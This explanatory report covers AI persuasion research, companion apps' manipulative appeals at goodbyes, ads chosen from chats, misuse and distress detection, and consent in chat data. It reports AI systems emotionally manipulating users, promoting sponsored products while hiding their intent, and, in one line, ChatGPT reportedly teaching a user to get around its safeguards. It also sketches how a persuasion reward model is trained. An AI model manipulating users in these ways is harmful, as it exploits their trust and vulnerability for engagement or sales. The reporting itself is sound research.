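To teach a chatbot which messages persuade people, a company would train a reward model to predict how far a reply will move someone towards a chosen opinion or purchase. This requires examples with known results, but ordinary chat logs seldom record the user's opinion before and after an argument. The company would have to rely on rougher signs, such as the user writing "good point" or clicking on a link.

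To time its messages, a chatbot could use a classifier that estimates how receptive the user is. It could then hold a message back until the user is more receptive, or change its tone.

*MERIT* (2026) is a research system for selling insurance. For each customer persona, it stores summaries of past conversations, an estimate of how persuadable the persona is, a turn-by-turn record of which strategies worked, and a record of how the persona negotiated. Before each reply, it retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from earlier conversations.

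### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much personal facts add compared with other ways of making a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a chat with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive chat. The table shows how much each change added to the shift in opinion.

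| Change | Extra shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | +3.50 |
| A persuasion reward model, added to open models | +2.32 |
| A persuasion reward model, added to commercial models | +0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
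| Personalisation | +0.43 |

The team trained the reward model on records of 56,283 conversations and of how far each participant's opinion had moved. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one that the reward model predicted would move the participant's opinion most. This raised a small open model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

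The team tested three ways to personalise the model: giving it the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on examples that included nine demographic and political facts, and building personal data into the reward model. No method added more than one point. Personalisation added 0.43 points, which is small compared with the 9.4 points by which the average condition in the study shifted opinions.

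The quantity of information mattered far more. Each additional checkable claim in a chat was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The most persuasive models were also often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

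### Why the findings on personalisation differ

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit from personal data. In 600 short debates, 900 people argued against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without it. This means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time, leaving out ties.

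That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of the data. The paper first reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later found a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is 49% higher odds with personal data, with a margin of error from 3% lower to 128% higher. By the same conversion, the personalised version would win about 60% of untied comparisons with the plain one, though the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 69%.

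The two studies don't contradict each other, because with about 150 debates per version, Salvi and colleagues could not tell a small benefit, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, from a large one. The formats may also have affected the results. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage of the debates, so choosing an argument to suit the listener may have mattered more. In the British chats, the models could present many facts, and participants could explain their objections as they went along, so even an unpersonalised chatbot could respond to them.

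Neither study gave the model a person's chat history, which can include more personal facts than age or party affiliation, such as a brother's death. The small effect of demographic data is therefore weak evidence about how much months of private chats could add. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's messages to demographic traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics that this result did not show that personalisation is ineffective, and expected that other models or methods might do better.

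### Newer experiments

Results from 2026 are still mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed fundraising posts to 658 people in one experiment and 642 in another, and let them give some of a ten-cent bonus to the charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's demographic group, and some to a different group. Accurate personalisation helped only in the second experiment, and posts aimed at the wrong group did worse in the first. A company that guesses a user's traits wrongly may therefore persuade them less than it would with a generic message.

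Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested something closer to a real memory feature. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had either no personal information, summaries of the earlier sessions, or a profile based on a long questionnaire. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it were due more to repeated use than to personalisation. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, but the effects depended on where the personal information came from. The trial didn't test whether memory helps a chatbot persuade people of a particular view.

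Chatbots can already persuade well without knowledge of their users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that the models' advantage came from the amount of information they provided.

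A chatbot that is good at changing opinions may also not be good at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chats with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. A reward model trained on opinions might therefore be little help in selling insurance. A company selling things would learn more from records of what people clicked and bought.

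There is less evidence on receptivity, and it comes from body sensors instead of chat logs. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. People moved towards its position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. When the sensing was secret, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale.

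The sample was tiny, and only the chatbot with sensor data was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so those instructions may account for part of the effect. The finding makes it plausible that a chatbot could exploit a receptive moment, but it doesn't show that such moments can be identified from a chat log.

### Appeals to stay

A chatbot needs no sensors to recognise a goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found explicit farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of very long conversations. They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye.

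Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some claimed to be neglected, and a few described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never used emotional manipulation. The audit doesn't show why the apps reply this way. A company may have asked for such replies, or the model may have learned them from fiction or from training on engagement.

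To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other appeals worked less well, but all prolonged the chat.

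Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of people who kept writing after an appeal, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite. In a later experiment, these tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

The appeals came after only four messages, so they didn't depend on knowing the particular user. Williams and colleagues' simulation suggests that a chatbot trained on feedback could make such appeals only to users who respond to them.

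### Advertisements chosen from chats

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its apps. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use chats about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics in this way.

OpenAI puts advertisements in ChatGPT. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that this business reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for matching advertisements. A language model also reads the chat and suggests advertisements. The advertising system runs separately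 from the one that writes the replies, and OpenAI says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

Reports differ on whether ChatGPT uses a person's past chats to choose ads. In *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that it uses the current conversation and not past chats or memories. In *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, Teixeira (2026), writing from Brazil in the same month, reports that it does use chat history. The rules may vary by country or by the user's settings. Teixeira adds that OpenAI says it does not share personal data with advertisers.

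Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular ChatGPT users, according to tests by 404 Media, a technology news site, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026). OpenAI told the site that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers can't see who matched. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) traced a cookie that lets OpenAI link a person's visits to advertisers' websites with their ChatGPT account.

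OpenAI checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and tries to keep advertisements out of conversations where the user is emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This should stop an insurer's advertisement from appearing while the bereaved man talks about his brother, but it might not stop one a week later, when he asks about family budgets.

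Most public evidence on the effects comes from companies that sell advertising measurement. One of them found that it cost WeightWatchers 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through paid search. OpenAI selected these results for publication. They also measure sales, so they don't show whether customers were glad they bought, or how much of the effect came from what people had typed.

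*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides better evidence. In its experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked one book in five as sponsored, at random, so people choosing by chance would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

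| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

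Position alone made little difference, but a chatbot that argued for the sponsored books more than doubled their share. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep advertisements away from the system that writes replies. Labels were not an adequate substitute, since the small drop they produced could have been due to chance. However, the stakes were low. Most participants took a dollar when offered one in place of the book, so probably few cared much which book they chose. People would probably resist more if the product were an expensive insurance policy.

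OpenAI is also testing something closer to the persuasive chatbot. *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces "Sponsored Agents", which let a person who clicks on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The person knows that the agent represents a seller, but the participants who saw warnings and labels knew this too, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book.

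### Training on logs in order to persuade

There appears to be no public record of a developer training a chatbot on its users' logs to change their opinions or sell them products. Developers disclose so little about their training data that this is only weak evidence that none has done so. The nearest documented case is Meta's AI characters, which may have learned to persuade people to keep chatting because Meta chose some of their training examples by predicted engagement. Hackenburg and colleagues did train a reward model to change political opinions, but they used chats with recruited participants who rated their opinions before and after.

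Ordinary chat logs lack those ratings, but advertising can supply a substitute. OpenAI has made it easier for advertisers to send purchase records to its advertising system. A company that could link those purchases to chats would know which conversations ended in a sale, and could train a model on those outcomes. Keeping advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers therefore requires separation in the training data as well as when ChatGPT writes an answer.

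### Developers' policies and tests

Policies differ on whether persuasion is a severe risk or a matter of ordinary conduct. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets safety requirements for its most capable models. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Under those rules, Claude could mention the brother when recommending the check-up, but could not use the man's grief to sell him insurance.

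Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation and published results when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues describe the method, which they used in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers either instructed the model to use manipulative tactics or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers then measured changes in belief and asked participants to commit real money.

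The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, and the results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed their minds. A developer that only counts these tactics could therefore miss a model that is very effective with a few of them. Measuring only changed minds could miss failed attempts at manipulation.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Selling someone an overpriced insurance policy might not count as significant harm, even if the chatbot exploited their grief over a death to do it.

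The Google studies recruited people for short tasks, so they don't show how persuasive a model could be with months of remembered chats. A developer could test this by recruiting volunteers who already use the memory feature, switching it on for a random half of the persuasive conversations, and comparing how many people changed their minds with and without it.

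## Finding misuse and users in danger

The chat logs that could help a company persuade its users can also help it find people who are using the chatbot to harm others and people who may harm themselves. Both groups are tiny compared with the total number of users, so even a search that is rarely wrong will flag many people who belong to neither.

### One message, one account or many accounts

The simplest kind of detection judges one message at a time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools for this, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets software recognise a known abuse image without anyone looking at it. Hash-matching suits material that is illegal whatever the sender's reasons. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an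 American non-profit, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

The meaning of most messages depends on who sent them. "Which door do the judges use at the county courthouse?" could come from a juror, a reporter or a man who wants to hurt a judge, so a company can also look at the account's activity over time. If the same person wrote last week that the judge in his custody case deserved to suffer, the question about the door is much more worrying.

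ChatGPT now has some of this context when it replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In simulated dangerous situations spanning several chats, OpenAI's changes increased safe replies by 52% when the user might harm others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 52% could mean a rise from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 91%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A note that confused a novelist's plot with the novelist's own plans could make ChatGPT wary of an innocent person.

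Some misuse is visible only across many accounts. If 100 accounts each ask for one glowing review of the same vitamin pill, any one request looks harmless, but together they look like a seller's campaign. Developers can find such patterns without knowing them in advance by using software to group similar chats and having staff investigate any group that looks odd.

### What Clio found

Anthropic uses Clio for this kind of search. In one large group of chats, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual chat broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues also describe a network of accounts that used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and several high-traffic accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

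Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on a Clio result alone. A group can include people who merely asked for something similar, so authorised staff look at the flagged accounts first.

Anthropic has also run Clio when new kinds of misuse seemed likely. In October 2024, the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and its safety team ran Clio on chats that used this ability and refined its safeguards based on the results. Before that year's American elections, the team ran Clio on chats about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

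Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its existing classifiers. Claude rated a random sample of chats from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared each group's average rating with the share of its chats that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two methods mostly agreed, and the team could look for errors in the groups where they didn't.

The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because a CV contains personal details that a stalker might collect. They also wrongly flagged programmers asking about security and Dungeons & Dragons players describing how much damage their monsters did. But they flagged only 60% of the chats in a group about extremely sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers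 missed. The comparison also relies on Claude's ratings being correct, so some of the apparent errors may be Claude's.

Clio is little help in finding one dangerous person, because it looks for patterns that many chats share. Someone planning an attack alone would probably not stand out in any group of chats.

### Cases from threat reports

AI companies publish threat reports that describe some of the operations they have stopped. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but that the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from these requests that Chinese law enforcement was running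 a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI banned the account, as Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters.

The same threat report describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers pressed their targets to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI estimated that the scammers were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

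In August, OpenAI described an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, and that the people behind it had tried to hide their Russian origins. OpenAI banned the accounts. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

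In these cases, the chats led investigators to activity that was mostly happening elsewhere. But companies choose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from the reports what share of such operations the companies find.

### Looking for distress

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching chats for fraud, foreign influence and, as the law required, child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe.

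The *Times* later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One user who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

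That month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that a small team reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could report imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered the chats too private. By November, it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive alerts if their children showed signs of planning to harm themselves.

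OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress. The numbers of people in the table are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure Platformer used in its calculation.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
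| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice. The estimates also cover a single week, so the total over a year will be much larger if different people go through a crisis each week. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But being prone to delusions is much more common than showing signs of psychosis in a given week.

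The estimates show that the company has a very large number of vulnerable users. Some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal, so the estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

OpenAI also used what it had learned to improve the model's replies, which doesn't require anyone to report a user. Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult test chats and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

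### The base-rate problem

Identifying the individuals behind such estimates is harder because the base rate, the share of users who are actually in danger, is so low. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in danger, and a test catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 950 users who are in danger and 9,990 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
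| In danger | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not in danger | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, or about 9%. The test is good, but 1% of a very large group is still far more people than 95% of a very small one. In general, if r is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the test catches and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

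share of alarms that are right = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Catching more of the true cases hardly changes the result. Even with a test that caught all 1,000, only about 9% of alarms would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1% of people instead of 1%, there would be 999 false alarms, and about 49% of all alarms would be right. But a stricter test usually misses more people who are in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

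False alarms can also distort estimates of how common distress is. Suppose OpenAI's system flagged 0.07% of users in total, catching 95% of those with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagging 0.05% of everyone else. The true rate would then be only about 0.02%, or roughly 170,000 people instead of 560,000. OpenAI gave no error rates for its detection and warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably.

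A company can have people check the alarms, but the test in the table would produce about 8.8 million of them among 800 million users. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 730,000 hours. A real system therefore has to produce far fewer false alarms or automatically choose which alarms people see. Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the software, because both work from the same text. If a user has written a convincing first-person story about a murder, a reviewer may be no better than the software at telling whether it is fiction.

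How accurate an alarm needs to be depends on how the company responds to it. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to 11 people and only one of them needs it, the other ten lose almost nothing. If the police visit all 11, ten people have to explain private chats to an officer at the door, and the visit may make things worse for someone who is frightened or unwell.

### Telling family or friends

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate one adult to be alerted if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message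 saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without any of the chat.

Alerting a contact the user has nominated, and telling that person very little, limits the harm from a false alarm. The user also gets a chance to speak to the contact first. But isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and people in a crisis may not have set up the feature beforehand.

Parents can link their accounts to their teenagers' and may receive alerts about acute distress, also without seeing the chats. A teenager has less control over who receives the alert, which is a problem if the parent is causing the distress. A company could let teenagers name another trusted adult, which OpenAI said in August 2025 it was exploring.

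### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Threats against other people raise a different problem, because the potential victims can't consent to the company keeping quiet. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for chats describing gun violence, and human reviewers examined it. Staff debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it.

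About eight months later, in February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Police allege that the 18-year-old shooter murdered eight people, wounded about 25 others and then killed herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary added that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June under the new rules.

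OpenAI also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who return. It had discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria several months before the letter, so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A company that loosens its criteria could also apply the new ones to accounts it recently banned for violence. There are far fewer such accounts than chats, and people have already reviewed many of them.

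Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police but the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Other lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for overruling the reviewers, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has yet tested these claims.

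Outsiders still know little about what the reviewers saw. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused to give the province the chats and is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. An American journalist has since revealed some of the conversations. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

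The province argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. That may be true, but the police would have needed grounds to act, and their action would have had to make a difference eight months later. However, the police can check a report against information OpenAI doesn't have, such as gun records or earlier calls to the same address, so a warning that seems too vague to OpenAI may still be useful to them.

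The case also looks clearer in hindsight, because people who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone don't make the news. If ten users in a million were planning an attack, the test in the example would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people. Only about one in 1,000 flagged users would be planning an attack. Human review should improve those odds a great deal, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much.

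### How often OpenAI contacts the police

By April 2026, OpenAI's stated rule was to notify the police when chats indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made over 200 referrals between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI had about 910 million weekly users at the start of the year, so this is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so the number doesn't show how much difference the new criteria made.

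Police and other government agencies can also ask for users' data. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of chats or other user material in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI (2026) says its policy is to disclose data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

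OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To show whether the referral rule works, the report would have to include the number of cases that staff reviewed and what the police found when they followed up. The total number of referrals alone wouldn't show how many prevented an attack and how many were false alarms, such as a novelist reported for writing a violent scene.

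The company will also let ChatGPT end conversations when users fixate on violence, and ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they show no violent intent. Withholding these details will frustrate some teenagers with innocent questions, but refusing to answer does much less damage than mistakenly reporting someone to the police.

### A duty to look

The argument for searching chats for danger starts with the fact that companies already search them for other things. OpenAI was looking for fraud and foreign influence while people in psychological distress were writing to ChatGPT every day. A company that can find a fake think tank can hardly claim that it can't look for a suicidal teenager. It also has a particular responsibility when its product may be making someone's distress worse. ChatGPT was writing half of each conversation with Adam Raine, whereas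 a telephone company takes no part in its customers' calls.

A company that doesn't examine its chat logs also can't tell whether its product is harming people. OpenAI learned about some of the delusional conversations of early 2025 because users happened to email its leaders, but people in serious trouble may be among the least likely to complain.

Under Canada's proposed Bill C-34, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others, and direct the user to immediate support from a person. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault adds that companies would have to describe their procedures for contacting the police and disclose how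 often they contact them.

Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to monitor proactively for all harmful content. A chatbot can recognise and respond to a suicidal message without staff seeing the chat, so a law could require companies to intervene without requiring them to report. Even so, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's implications for constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill could affect.

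The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies every reason to avoid breaking the rules. The concern is plausible even without fines, because a company left to protect itself will tend to report too many people. If it fails to report a future attacker, it may face lawsuits and terrible publicity, but if it reports a harmless person, that person suffers most of the harm.

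Monitoring may also stop people from seeking help. Someone who is ashamed of suicidal thoughts may tell a chatbot because they think no other person will find out. If they expect a call to their parents or a visit from the police, they may say nothing, and the chatbot can't suggest a helpline or encourage them to talk to a friend. Or they may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on numbers that nobody seems to have. Suppose that 1,000 suicidal people would confide in an unmonitored chatbot, and that it would persuade 100 of them to get help. If monitoring deterred a fifth of the 1,000 and the rest were just as likely to follow the chatbot's advice, the chatbot would persuade 20 fewer people to get help. Alerts to family or the police would have to help more than 20 others to outweigh that loss. If monitoring deterred only 1%, alerts would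 have to help only one or two.

No published study appears to examine how monitoring affects what people tell a chatbot. A company could get some evidence by randomly varying how prominently it explains its existing alerts and comparing how often users in each group mention suicide. It would also need to survey people who use the chatbot less afterwards, because some of them may have decided to keep quiet.

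## Consent, second uses and access inside the company

People may also hold back because they don't know who else will read a chat or what the company will do with it later. Suppose a bus driver types, "I've had three panic attacks at the wheel this month. If I tell my manager, I'll lose my licence. How do I stop them?" He wants advice and hasn't thought about what will happen to the message.

Consent is a user's agreement to a particular use of their data. European law recognizes it as valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Purpose limitation is the legal principle that a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Internal access means that a company's staff and contractors can see raw chats or the findings drawn from them.

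A company can handle consent, second uses or internal access well and still get another of them wrong. Suppose the driver reads a clear explanation and agrees to training, and the company uses his chat only for that. He has given informed consent and there is no second use, but internal access is far too wide if all 5,000 employees can search the chats by keyword. Another company might let only two vetted specialists open his chat, and record each time they do, but never tell him that people read chats. He has not given informed consent, even though the access rules are strict.

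The table applies the same ideas to four things that could later happen to his message.

| Later use | Consent | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor grades the chatbot's reply | Doubtful if he didn't know that people read chats | Respected, if he shared the chat to improve the model | Acceptable if the contractor sees only what grading requires |
| A growth team uses it to time reminders to anxious users | Missing | Breached | Can be narrow, if the team sees only a summary |
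| A court orders the company to hand it over | Not needed | The law overrides it | Widens to the other side's lawyers and experts |
| A buyer acquires it in a bankruptcy | Rests on a clause in the privacy policy | Respected only if the buyer runs a similar service | Passes to another company |

The growth team's use is the hardest to detect because nobody on the team has to open the driver's chat. A company that restricts access only to raw text could therefore break its promise to him even if everyone followed its access rules.

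### Defaults and opt-outs

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six American developers' privacy policies, found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept the chats indefinitely. The table compares the rules for personal accounts at four companies.

| Company | Training on personal chats | What the user can switch off | What continues afterwards |
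|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | Training on new chats | Storage, safety checks, training on chats the user rates |
| Anthropic | The user chooses, and can change the choice later | Future training on old and new chats | Storage, safety checks, use of flagged chats to train safety models |
| Google | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Training on later chats | Storage for 72 hours, use of any feedback the user sends |
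| Meta | On by default | No general switch; Europeans can object | Storage for as long as Meta considers necessary |

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule about training on chats. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled this out unless the user had opted in or reported the material, or a safety review had flagged it. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described the company's approach as "opt-in". In August 2025, Anthropic asked every consumer user to decide whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October, after which they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude.

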